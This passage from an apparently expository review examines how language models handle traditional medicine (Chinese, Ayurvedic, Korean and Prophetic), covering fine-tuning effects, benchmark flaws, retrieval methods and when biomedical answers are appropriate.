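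BenCao scored about 10.5 points higher than GPT-4o on body constitution, a Chinese medicine classification of people into types such as qi-deficient or phlegm-damp. The cause of the gain is unclear because BenCao can also call a separate program that classifies photographs of tongues, and because the team had adjusted the system using samples from the evaluation set.

On the 60 real patients, BenCao ranked above GPT-4o on average but beat the physicians on fewer patients (46, versus 50 for GPT-4o). BenCao's own team ran the comparison. BenCao's published instructions forbid it to diagnose or prescribe, so it presumably had different instructions for this test.

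Even so, instructions are the obvious first remedy for drift. They take little work to write, and a developer can remove them when someone asks a biomedical question. Testing GPT-4o with only the sentence "Answer within Chinese medicine" would show how much the 1,000 texts add.

### Forgetting and over-correction

Further training changes the same parameters that hold a model's other abilities, so it can make the model worse at things outside the new material, which is called forgetting. The damage would be over-correction if a model trained on Chinese medicine answered an ordinary biomedical question with Chinese medical concepts, for example by explaining a heart attack as stagnant qi and recommending herbs.

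Li and colleagues are the only team of the five to publish biomedical knowledge scores from before and after the further training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Stage | Chinese medicine knowledge (%) | Biomedical knowledge (%) | Combined diagnosis (%) | Questioning a patient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3-14B | 71.6 | 68.5 | 55.0 | 57.0 |
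| After fine-tuning | 78.6 | 82.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 |
| After training on pairs | 87.6 | 82.3 | 74.6 | 60.7 |

The biomedical knowledge score rose by about 14 points, which is evidence against the idea that learning Chinese medicine must weaken a model's biomedical knowledge. But Li and colleagues aimed to combine the two systems, and many of their training cases include a diagnosis from each. Some of the gain may also reflect greater consistency rather than more knowledge, because a single-choice answer counted only if the model gave it in three separate runs.

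After fine-tuning, the model scored about 10 points lower at questioning a patient over several turns. Tests of knowledge and diagnosis alone would not have shown this decline. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly overwrote the model's general skill at conversation. Training on pairs of answers then raised the score above its level before fine-tuning.

Yin and colleagues found another loss when they tested rival models. Several models tuned on Chinese medicine couldn't answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, however the team worded the prompt. TCMChat was one of them, but its base model, Baichuan2-7B-Chat, was also tested and isn't named among the failures. Yin and colleagues suspect the models' small size is the cause, but TCMChat and its base model are the same size, so the further training is a more likely cause.

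Training a model for something else may also make it forget some of what it knows about a less common subject such as Chinese medicine. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.7% on Cheng and colleagues' Chinese medicine exam, while a version that DeepSeek had trained further on general reasoning examples scored 28.7%, not far above guessing. The 70-billion-parameter pair showed a smaller drop, from 68.4% to 57.5%. Some of the difference may come from badly formatted answers. The lower starting scores also make the gains from tuning look larger. Training on Cheng and colleagues' data raised DeepSeek's 8B version to 77.4%, which is 49 points above its own starting score but 29 above the original Llama's.

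Some tuned models seem to give many different patients the same few answers. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same formula, Tianma Gouteng decoction, to 32 of the 60 real patients. It gave 17 of the 60 a biomedical diagnosis of acute hepatitis with jaundice, including a woman with polycystic ovary syndrome. High exam scores don't rule out this problem. BianCang had given 42 of the patients the same lung diagnosis, yet its 14B version scored 91.2% on Hua and colleagues' licensing questions, almost the same as Lingdan. Nobody tested the models that these two were built on with the same patients, so the tuning may not be the cause.

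Hua and colleagues mixed general text and mathematics into Lingdan-V2's training to preserve its other abilities, but they published no test of general or biomedical ability afterwards. During reinforcement learning, they also left out a common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave before this stage. The only loss they mention is that the 14B model became slightly worse at extracting facts from clinical records.

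A before-and-after test of drift wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give the untuned Qwen3-14B and the 14B Lingdan the fatty liver cases from Wang and colleagues, and count the biomedical aims that each model presents as Chinese treatment principles. They could then ask both models ordinary biomedical questions and count the answers that mention qi or damp-heat. If the first count fell and the second stayed near zero, the training would have reduced drift without over-correcting. The TreeProbe questions could also test whether a model trained heavily on Chinese medicine drifts towards it more often when asked about Tibetan medicine.

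## Training a small model on Ayurveda

Most of the Chinese medicine models in the previous section started from models that could already pass a licensing exam. Ayurveda is a harder test of further training, because small general models answer its exam questions only a little better than chance. In *AyurParam*, Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2.9 billion parameters on questions generated from about 1,000 Ayurvedic books. It answered 40.0% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 33.2% for the best model of similar size they tested.

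The training probably taught the model some Ayurveda, but how much is uncertain. The paper gives no score for the base model, and a small general model missing from its comparison did almost as well as the trained model in English.

### Vata, pitta and kapha

Ayurveda explains illness through three *doshas*, the Indian counterparts of Tibetan wind, bile and phlegm. Vata is dry, light and mobile, and drives movement and breathing. Pitta is hot and drives digestion. Kapha is heavy and moist, and gives the body its bulk and lubrication. An Ayurvedic doctor works out which dosha is disturbed and treats it with its opposites, such as warm, oily food for too much vata. Exam questions also cover *rasayana* (tonic treatments) and *panchakarma*, a set of five cleansing procedures that includes purging and enemas.

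A multiple-choice question might ask where in the body vata has its main seat, with the lungs, the brain, the colon and the stomach as options. A model that translates vata as "air" might choose the lungs, and one trained on articles comparing vata to nerve signals might choose the brain. The Ayurvedic answer is the colon, which is why enemas are a standard treatment for disturbed vata.

### 14,963 exam questions

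*BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) contains 74,166 exam questions on Indian agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda. The Ayurveda part has 9,348 questions in English and 5,615 in Hindi, each with four options.

The questions come from official exam papers, but it's hard to tell which ones. Only one exam on the published list has Ayurveda in its name, a national postgraduate entrance test for the years 2022 to 2025. Four years of one test can't have supplied nearly 15,000 questions, so most must come from exams that are listed under other names or not listed at all.

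Most of the papers were PDFs. A program converted them to text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then extracted the questions and answers. Its instructions for Ayurveda papers were never to skip a question, to make up placeholder options where the text was too corrupted to read, and to infer the answer from patterns as a last resort. Experts then checked the questions and corrected those they judged poor. Because there were so many questions, they may have missed some invented options or wrong answers.

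GPT-4o scored highest, with 62.8% in English and 54.7% in Hindi. Its results and those of Qwen3-235B varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o (%) | Qwen3-235B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and statistics | 210 | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| Diagnostics and pathology | 80 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| Preventive and public health | 453 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Herbs and their preparation | 2,972 | 54.8 | 49.4 |
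| Fundamentals and classical treatises | 1,541 | 53.4 | 55.2 |
| Panchakarma and rasayana | 1,308 | 50.8 | 49.5 |

The models did best on subjects that overlap with biomedicine or general science and worst on those specific to Ayurveda, which is the pattern a knowledge gap would produce. The three easy subjects make up only 5% of the questions, so they raise the overall scores very little.

Both models scored lower in Hindi. The Hindi questions aren't presented as translations of the English ones, so they could be harder. But a 4-billion-parameter version of Nemotron built for Hindi scored 33.4% in English and 33.8% in Hindi, which suggests that the Hindi questions aren't much harder.

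### From 1,000 books to 4.75 million examples

Gorugantu and colleagues started from Param-1, a small model for English and Hindi made by BharatGen, an Indian consortium that includes IIT Bombay. The books they used contain about 54.5 million words on 150,000 pages, in Sanskrit, Hindi, Marathi and English. Lingdan-V2's continued pretraining probably used more than a hundred times as much text.

The researchers used the syllabus of India's Ayurveda degree to set quotas for each subject, so that easily available manuals wouldn't crowd out the rest. They also excluded texts without a clear open licence and removed near-duplicate pages. Larger models, mainly Qwen3-235B, then wrote questions and answers from the remaining passages, with instructions to use only information from the passage.

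The training examples are in English and Hindi, but Gorugantu and colleagues describe no separate translation step. Qwen3 presumably translated the Sanskrit and Marathi as it wrote the examples. If it misread a Sanskrit verse, the mistake could end up in the training data. One of the automatic checks measured how many words an answer shared with its source passage, which would help little when the passage was in Sanskrit and the answer in English. Another model judged doubtful cases.

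Ayurvedic practitioners reviewed examples from 50 to 300 pages in each of ten books, which is at most 2% of the pages. The team used the practitioners' criticisms to improve the instructions, and practitioners later audited more samples. The filters also rejected answers that prescribed treatment, so the training data had few examples of what a patient would most likely ask for.

The finished set has about 4.75 million examples:

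| Type of example | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning over several turns | 1.51 |
| Plain questions and answers | 1.27 |
| Questions about a given passage | 1.07 |
| Multiple-choice and similar questions | 0.90 |

That is about 32 examples per page, or one for every 11 words of source text. Asking about the same fact in several ways may well help a small model remember it, but it can't add facts that the books don't contain.

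Training used only supervised fine-tuning, with no continued pretraining on the books themselves. The model went through all the examples three times, which took about two days on a single server.

### The missing starting score

Gorugantu and colleagues don't report how Param-1 did before this training. Devane and colleagues do list Ayurveda scores for "Param-1", but those scores are identical to AyurParam's in both languages, at all three difficulty levels and on all four question types. Training on millions of examples can't have left every score unchanged to two decimal places, so the label in one of the papers must be wrong.

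The scores listed for Param-1 probably belong to AyurParam. The model averaged 32.9% on finance, agriculture and law, and scored 40.0% on Ayurveda, 7 points higher. The other 14 small models with at least a billion parameters all did worse on Ayurveda than on the other three subjects, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. If the untuned Param-1 followed the same pattern, it would have scored about 29 to 33% on Ayurveda, so the training would have added roughly 7 to 11 points.

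This estimate assumes that the finance, agriculture and law scores come from the untuned model. BharatGen also publishes FinanceParam and LegalParam, so the same mix-up could affect those scores. Running the original Param-1 on the Ayurveda questions would show whether the estimate is right.

### Larger models, and one small one

The AyurParam paper compares its model mostly with instruction-tuned models of up to 27 billion parameters. Devane and colleagues tested more models on the same questions, including pretrained versions without instruction tuning.

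| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) | All (%) | In the AyurParam paper's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 54.7 | 59.7 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.3 | 54.8 | 58.2 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.6 | 48.1 | 52.8 | No |
| Gemma 2 27B, pretrained | 50.7 | 42.3 | 47.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 46.0 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 48.2 | 37.9 | 44.3 | No |
| AyurParam | 41.1 | 38.0 | 40.0 | Yes |
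| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 40.5 | 33.9 | 38.0 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained | 40.6 | 31.9 | 37.3 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 35.3 | 29.7 | 33.2 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 35.2 | 28.5 | 32.7 | Yes |

AyurParam beat the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, a model nine times its size, but the pretrained version of the same Gemma scored 7.5 points higher than AyurParam. The scoring method is a more likely reason for the difference between the two Gemma versions than instruction tuning erasing that much knowledge of Ayurveda. For most open models, Devane and colleagues gave a plain list of options and counted the one with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model tuned for conversation may do badly in that format. They instructed the largest models to reply with a letter instead, so those scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

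The most useful small model to compare with AyurParam is the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B. In English, AyurParam answered only about 48 more of the 9,348 questions correctly than Qwen2.5-3B did, a difference that could be due to chance. In Hindi, it answered about 345 more of the 5,615 questions correctly. At least on this test, a developer who needs a small model would therefore gain little from AyurParam for English questions but more for Hindi ones.

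Qwen3-235B, which generated most of AyurParam's training examples, had no special training in Ayurveda but scored 18 points higher than AyurParam. AyurParam's practical advantage is that it can run on much cheaper hardware.

### Knowledge, exam practice or reasoning

A model that knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40%, the same as AyurParam. So even after training on 1,000 books, AyurParam may know fairly little of what the exams cover. The gain could come from facts in the books, practice with multiple-choice questions, or better reasoning about doshas and treatment.

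Practice with the question format could explain part of AyurParam's lead, since its training data included 900,000 multiple-choice and similar questions. AyurParam scored 40.1% on the 14,717 ordinary multiple-choice questions, 7 percentage points more than Llama 3.2 3B. On the other 246, which involve filling a blank, matching two columns or judging a reason for a statement, AyurParam got 75 right and Llama got 85. That difference could be chance, but AyurParam had no lead on these questions.

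BharatGen could test whether AyurParam's score comes from knowledge of Ayurveda or practice with multiple-choice questions by giving the same questions to FinanceParam, which was not trained on Ayurveda. If FinanceParam's training also included many multiple-choice questions, any points AyurParam scored above it would more likely come from the Ayurveda books.

The results by difficulty give little sign of better reasoning:

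| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AyurParam | 43.9 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained | 41.2 | 33.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 36.4 | 29.7 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 43.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 52.8 | 47.1 |

AyurParam's lead over Llama shrinks from 7.5 points on easy questions to 2.7 on hard ones, and the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better than AyurParam on the hard ones. Only 705 questions are labeled hard, so these differences are uncertain. gpt-oss-120b assigned the difficulty labels, and it may have marked some questions hard because they concerned obscure texts, not because they required several steps of reasoning.

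Gorugantu and colleagues say that AyurParam improved most in general medicine and pharmacology but still struggled with panchakarma and classical literature. They publish no scores by subject. Because they generated the training examples from known passages, they could compare the model's gains on facts that appear in the training books with its gains on facts that don't. If the gain were largest on the facts in the books and close to zero on the others, that would be good evidence that the model learned from the books.

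Measuring reasoning would require a different test. For example, a practitioner could describe a new patient whose signs point to two doshas, ask the model which one to treat first, and judge the explanation. Gorugantu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test consultations, open-ended answers or the safety of the model's advice.

### The same team on both sides

*AyurParam* shares eight of its ten authors with *BHASHABENCH V1*, and BharatGen published the two papers within a week of each other. A team that builds both a model and its test may choose training material that suits the questions, even without meaning to.

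Gorugantu and colleagues do not describe checking the training data for test questions. The exam papers are public, and some of the books could be exam guides that reprint old questions. A score of 40% makes it unlikely that AyurParam had memorised a large share of the test, but even 500 leaked questions could have raised its score by up to about two points. The team has both sets and could easily search the 4.75 million training examples for the test questions.

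BharatGen has since released Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model in the same family. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the tests reported for Param2, which cover Indian culture, reading comprehension and general knowledge but not BhashaBench. It also warns that developers report most of the results for Indian models themselves and often choose different tests. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 59.7% probably understates what the best general models can now do on these questions.

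### Wrong answers without a medical system

AyurParam's higher score is evidence of a smaller knowledge gap, but it doesn't show whether the model drifts less towards biomedicine, because neither team sorted the wrong answers by medical system.

Many questions couldn't reveal drift towards biomedicine. Devane and colleagues give an example about haritaki, a fruit used as a tonic, which asks what the term *tridoshahara* means. The correct option is that haritaki balances all three doshas. The wrong ones are that it balances only vata, balances only pitta, or has no effect on kapha. Every option belongs to Ayurveda, so even a model with a strong bias towards biomedicine would have no biomedical answer to choose.

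Other questions, like the invented one about the seat of vata, could reveal drift if Ayurvedic and biomedical doctors took a sample of a few hundred and marked each wrong option that a biomedical reading would favour. If Param-1 chose those options more often than other wrong ones and AyurParam didn't, the training would have reduced drift as well as filling in facts.

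## Supplying Korean and Islamic medical texts with the question

Developers can also change the text supplied with a question instead of the model's parameters. Korean researchers got GPT-4 to pass the licensing exam for Korean medicine doctors with better prompts alone, and some of them later helped build a chatbot that looks up answers in a textbook. Another team gave small models passages on Islamic medicine and had each model check its answer against modern science. Relevant passages clearly improved the answers. But if a model trained mostly on general text chooses the passages or judges the result, it can reintroduce bias.

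### GPT-4 and the Korean licensing exam

Korean medicine grew out of ancient Chinese medicine and has added its own theories, such as Sasang medicine, which divides people into four constitutional types and treats each type differently. Its doctors need a separate national licence. To pass the licensing exam, a candidate must score at least 60% overall and 40% in each of 12 subjects.

Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, used 340 questions from the January 2022 exam, each with five options. They couldn't find any of the questions on the web, so leaks are unlikely. They improved the prompt in steps, keeping each change when they added the next:

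| Prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions in Korean | 51.8 |
| Chinese characters added to technical terms | 57.6 |
| Instructions and questions translated into English | 60.5 |
| Instruction to reason step by step and choose one option | 63.7 |
| Most frequent answer from seven attempts | 66.2 |

The Chinese characters helped most. Korean medicine takes many of its terms from Chinese, but the exam prints them in the Korean alphabet, where different words can look identical. *Sanghan*, for example, can mean "cold damage", a classical category of disease, or "upper limit". Adding the characters distinguishes such words without explaining any medicine, so part of the apparent knowledge gap came from ambiguous spelling.

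Human candidates averaged 76.7% on the same questions. GPT-4 scored 40.0% on Korean health law (8 out of 20), exactly the minimum, so one more wrong answer there would have made it fail the whole exam. It also did badly on acupuncture (52.1%) and on the subject that covers Sasang medicine (43.8%), but scored 87.5% on herbs.

Five Korean medicine doctors sorted the questions by whether they required specialised knowledge of Korean medicine. GPT-4 got 82.4% right on the 136 that didn't and 55.4% on the 204 that did, so it would have failed an exam made up only of specialised questions. Jang and colleagues don't report how the candidates did on each group, so the specialised questions may have been harder for everyone.

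### Later models on the same licence

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, tested newer models on a more recent Korean medicine exam and on other professional exams. They asked the models to reason step by step but added no Chinese characters.

| Model | Korean medicine doctor (%) | Herbal pharmacist (%) | Physician (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83.3 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
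| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 76.4 | 93.0 | 92.7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, thinking | 75.7 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.1 | 73.4 | 72.7 |

Three of these models scored above the 2022 candidates' average, though on a different exam paper. All six still did worse on Korean medicine than on the physician exam, by 12 to 21 points. Some of that gap may come from physician questions leaking into the models' training data, because those questions are from an older public dataset.

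The models did much better on the herbal pharmacist exam, which fits GPT-4's high score on herbs in 2022. Chinese texts describe many of the same herbs, so a model can learn about them without training on much Korean text, but it has fewer sources on Sasang types.

EXAONE is a Korean model from LG, whose researchers ran the test. It scored 5.6 points higher on Korean medicine than Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model of the same size, and slightly lower on the physician exam. This is consistent with Korean training text helping with Korean medicine in particular, but the lead is only 16 questions.

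Qwen3-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and o3-mini all scored over 85% on the ordinary pharmacist exam but failed it because of the law section. Giving a model the relevant statute could correct that kind of gap.

### How a search program ranks passages

An ordinary retrieval system finds passages in four steps:

1. Split the store of texts into passages.
2. Convert each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, using an embedding model. Developers train this model to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
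3. Convert the question into a vector in the same way.
4. Rank the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's, and add the best few to the prompt.

The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors.

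Suppose someone asks why a weak spleen causes loose stools. An embedding model trained mostly on biomedical text might produce these invented vectors, each of length 5:

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (4, 3) | |
| Surgery for a ruptured spleen | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| How the spleen turns food into qi | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The system would put the surgery passage in the prompt, although the Korean medicine passage answers the question. The answering model might have interpreted the Korean medicine passage correctly, but would never receive it. If the store held only Korean medicine texts, the system couldn't retrieve the surgery passage, but it could still pick the wrong Korean medicine passage.

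A search model made for medicine could make this worse. *CliniQ* (2025), a test of searching patient records, describes MedCPT as specialised in biomedical retrieval because its developers trained it on PubMed search logs.

### Comparing vectors with doctors' judgements

In *Prompt-RAG*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether embedding models represent Korean medicine as well as biomedicine. They took ten passages from a Korean medicine physiology textbook and ten from a biomedical one, and used English and Korean versions of each. Two Korean medicine doctors judged whether the passages in each of the 45 possible pairs in each field were related.

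The researchers then computed how similar each pair's vectors were. The table shows the rank correlation between that similarity and the doctors' judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Embedding model | Korean medicine, in Korean | Biomedicine, in Korean | Biomedicine, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| voyage-02 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
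| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The Korean language explains only part of the problem. Switching the biomedical passages from English to Korean lowered the correlation by 0.03 to 0.29, depending on the model. Switching from biomedical passages to Korean medicine passages, both in Korean, lowered it by another 0.19 to 0.40.

For two of the models, the similarity between vectors for Korean medicine passages reflected shared wording more than shared meaning. The correlation between vector similarity and the share of tokens that two passages had in common was 0.43 for voyage-02 and 0.50 for ada-002. A search tool that uses these vectors could treat two passages as related because both often use the word "qi", even if one is about digestion and the other about emotions.

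The choice of passages may have exaggerated the difference. The biomedical passages cover clearly separate subjects, such as types of synapses, blood flow in the kidney and satiety. The Korean medicine passages include yin and yang, the six qi and the action of qi, which are harder to tell apart. The doctors may also have agreed less about the Korean medicine passages, and noisier human judgements would lower the correlation for any embedding model. With only 45 pairs, the difference between the two fields for E5-mistral could be due to chance.

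The experiment also compared passages with one another, not with patients' questions, so it doesn't show how often a search would miss the right passage. It doesn't show that searches favour biomedicine either, because no pair combined a Korean medicine passage with a biomedical one. Ranking passages from both fields together for the same questions would test this directly.

### Choosing from a table of contents

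Prompt-RAG replaces the vectors with a table of contents. The system gives GPT-4 the question and a book's headings, and GPT-4 picks the five most useful headings. The system then puts the sections under those headings in a prompt for GPT-3.5, which writes the answer.

Kang and colleagues tried this with *Introduction to Current Korean Medicine*, a textbook one of them co-wrote. They wrote 30 questions, and three Korean medicine doctors scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria. Two comparison systems used ada-002 vectors to find fragments of 50 or 100 tokens, and also used GPT-3.5 to write the answers.

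| System | Relevance | Readability | Informativeness | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, no book | 1.71 | 1.90 | 0.67 | Not given |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, no book | 1.83 | 1.92 | 1.03 | Not given |
| Vectors, 50-token fragments | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| Vectors, 100-token fragments | 1.80 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 7.0 |
| Prompt-RAG | 1.96 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 24.8 |

Searching the book by vectors improved GPT-3.5's answers little. When the search used 50-token fragments, the answers were no more informative than those GPT-3.5 gave without the book. Prompt-RAG made them more than twice as informative.

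Poor vectors may not be the main reason Prompt-RAG did better. The vector system that used 50-token fragments supplied 300 of them, each about a sentence long, whereas Prompt-RAG supplied whole sections of connected text. Prompt-RAG also had help from GPT-4, which the vector systems didn't. Using vectors to choose whole sections would have been a fairer comparison.

Prompt-RAG also moves the risk of bias to a different model, GPT-4, which has to match a question about loose stools to a heading about the spleen. GPT-4 had missed nearly half of the specialised questions on the licensing exam. The headings give it some help because specialists in Korean medicine wrote the book. But the method needs a good table of contents that fits in the prompt, and Kang and colleagues had to drop some headings to make theirs fit.

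Imperfect vectors can still be useful. In *Improving TCM question answering through tree-organized self-reflective retrieval with LLMs*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a store from 33 Chinese medicine textbooks and searched it with ada-002, the model with a correlation of only 0.17 in the Korean test. They also used keyword matching and a tree that links each passage to its chapter and topic. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 19.85 points on Chinese medicine licensing questions, but from 27% to only 38% on questions about the classics.

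### Tibbe-AG and Prophetic medicine

Sayeed, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Agentic*, built Tibbe-AG, a system for Islamic medicine that adds a self-critique after retrieval. They hope it will help students of Unani, a tradition with Greek roots that Muslim scholars developed and many people in India still use. Their introduction describes Avicenna's eleventh-century *Canon of Medicine*, one of Unani's central texts.

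The test's 30 questions all come from two modern collections of Prophetic medicine, the health advice that Muslims trace to Muhammad and the Quran. Each question has the form "What Prophetic remedy is recommended for" a particular ailment. The answers include foods, herbs, prayers, hygiene and wound care. Answering the questions doesn't require a diagnosis or Avicenna's theory of the humours, so the results provide little evidence about Unani.

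Sayeed and colleagues compared three versions of the system:

- The model receives only the question.
- A vector search adds passages on Prophetic medicine to the prompt.
- The same model then gets its draft back and revises it. It checks the draft against the passages, adds a biological mechanism for the remedy, and removes or flags unsafe advice.

They used small versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama 3. GPT-4.5 was the main grader, and o4-mini, Claude 4 and Gemini graded the same answers as a check. The graders used 3C3H, a score that combines correctness, completeness, conciseness, helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An incorrect answer gets zero whatever its other qualities. A correct and complete answer with 4 out of 5 on each of the other four criteria, which counts as 0.75, gets (1 + 1 + 4 × 0.75)/6 = 0.83. The table gives the average across the four graders.

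| Base model | Question only | With passages | With passages and self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The passages raised the scores by about 0.23, and self-critique raised them by about another 0.10. The gain from the passages varied a lot by grader, from about 0.13 with o4-mini to over 0.30 with Claude 4 and Gemini. Sayeed and colleagues' headline figure, a 13% improvement from retrieval, matches only o4-mini's scores.

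A large gain from retrieval isn't surprising, because the researchers based the questions on remedies from the same kind of text that the system searched. The questions are still a fair test of whether a small model can use a reference text, which is what many users would want. Supplying an expert consensus similarly helped ChatGLM4 recommend treatments for fatty liver disease.

The models were small even for 2025, and a newer one might depend less on the passages. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the Quran, Islamic law and hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.8%. The test has no medical section, but hadith are a main source of Prophetic remedies.

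### A biomedical check on a Prophetic answer

During self-critique, the model compares its draft with the passages, which keeps the answer faithful to Prophetic medicine. It also adds mechanisms and removes unsafe advice. These changes draw on biomedicine, which ultimately determines which remedies stay and the explanation of why they are supposed to work.

The researchers' example of a mechanism is ginger's effect on COX-2, an enzyme that many anti-inflammatory drugs block. When asked about stomach worms, Tibbe-AG recommended black seed and cited research on thymoquinone, a compound in the seed. Neither explanation comes from Prophetic medicine. A believer may use black seed because Muhammad recommended it, and an Unani doctor might choose it because its "hot" nature suits a cold illness. A reader of Tibbe-AG's answer could easily conclude that the remedy is worth using only because of the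 thymoquinone.

That is a form of drift, because the question asked for a Prophetic remedy and part of the answer is biomedical. Wang and colleagues counted such additions as confusion in ChatGPT's answers, but Sayeed and colleagues treat them as an improvement. In a separate comparison, they judged the three versions on four criteria, including whether answers contained scientific validation and clinical safety warnings. Only the version instructed to add these met both criteria.

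Prayers are the hardest remedies to explain with a mechanism. A model that has to give one can leave the prayer out or say that it reduces stress, which changes the reason for praying. The published results don't separate prayers from herbs. Counting the remedies of each kind that appear in the first draft but not in the final answer would show what the check removes.

The scientific side of the check is also weaker than it sounds, because the store contains texts on Prophetic medicine but no clinical trials. The model has to rely on its training for the biomedicine, and a small model can easily get a study wrong or invent one. Sayeed and colleagues call the final answers "scientifically validated", but the graders were language models, not doctors, pharmacists or specialists in Islamic medicine. Language models may score an answer higher because it sounds scientific.

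### The case for checking anyway

The safety part of the check seems justified because many people take traditional remedies alongside biomedical drugs. Tibbe-AG's answer on stomach worms included a warning about raw garlic for people with ulcers. Its answer on kidney stones included a warning that black seed could be risky with anticoagulants, and advice to see a urologist. A faithful summary of the Prophetic texts would not include the anticoagulant warning, because those drugs didn't exist when the texts were written.

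Some users will also want to know whether a remedy works. One of Sayeed and colleagues' example questions, "What foods help with joint pain?", doesn't mention Islam. Evidence from trials is relevant to that question, but not to a student's question about which remedy a particular hadith recommends. Islamic medicine also has rules for testing drugs, which Avicenna sets out in the *Canon*.

By contrast, the model in Liu and colleagues' system for Chinese medicine checks whether each retrieved passage is relevant, whether the passages support its answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. If the passages don't support the answer, the model writes another answer. These checks keep the answer within Chinese medicine, but an answer that repeated a harmful dose from a textbook would pass them.

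A developer could use both checks and keep their results separate. The model would first answer from the tradition's texts and check the answer only against them. It would then search a separate store of drug interactions and trials, and put anything relevant under a different heading. Someone who asked about black seed for kidney stones would see what the Prophetic texts recommend, followed by a biomedical warning about anticoagulants with a cited source.

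## When a Western default is an error and when it is sound advice

Whether a biomedical answer is a mistake depends on what the person asked and what could happen if they act on it. A test with a fixed answer key can show how often a model's answers differ from the key, but not whether those differences would hurt anyone. Three hypothetical requests show how much the standard for a good answer can change.

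### A student, a patient and a parent

Suppose a student of Tibetan medicine asks what the *Four Tantras* prescribe for a phlegm type of diabetes. She needs to know what the text says about humours, diet and medicines. A reply about metformin would be an error, however well metformin works, because she didn't ask how to treat anybody. A short safety note could still be useful, since some Tibetan pills contain processed mercury, but it should come after the answer.

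A man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a model which Chinese herb would improve his circulation. A model trained well on Chinese medicine could easily name danshen, the root of a red sage, because it is a standard choice in that tradition for stagnant blood. That answer would be correct in Chinese medicine but could be dangerous for him, because danshen can strengthen warfarin's effect, and doctors have reported serious bleeding in patients who took both.

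Telling him to forget about herbs isn't much better, because he may buy one anyway and not mention it to his doctor. A good reply would warn him against danshen, ask what else he takes, and tell him to keep taking the warfarin and to check any herb with a pharmacist first.

When a mother in rural Uganda asks how to treat her child's malaria, the biomedical default is right. WHO's *Global Malaria Programme* recommends testing the child first, then starting artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT) within 24 hours of the start of the fever. ACT pairs a drug made from the plant *Artemisia annua* with a second drug. If she can't get a test within two hours, a health worker should treat the child based on symptoms alone. *Africa Health Check*, by contrast, accepted only a herb as the answer to a malaria question, on the assumption that its filter had admitted only herbs as good as the drug.

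The answer the mother gets still has to suit where she lives. Chloroquine is a biomedical treatment, but recommending it would be bad advice in most of Africa. If the clinic is hours away and the child is having convulsions, she also needs to know whether a nearby health worker can give rectal artesunate before the journey. WHO has a field guide for this treatment.

### The case for adaptation

Bui and colleagues sort research on medical questions in different languages into two positions. One is consistency, in which a question gets the same answer in every language, and the other is adaptation, in which the answer can change to suit the medicine and customs of the person asking.

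People who favour adaptation point out that correct medical answers differ between places. American guidelines estimate fracture risk in osteoporosis by combining bone density with a tool that has about ten variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, age and sex. A model can lose marks for a good local answer. In one study that Bui and colleagues describe, a chatbot for women in India gave dietary advice suited to India, but lost marks under HealthBench's criteria for not matching a list of fish sold in America. It also lost marks on breastfeeding for leaving out American federal law.

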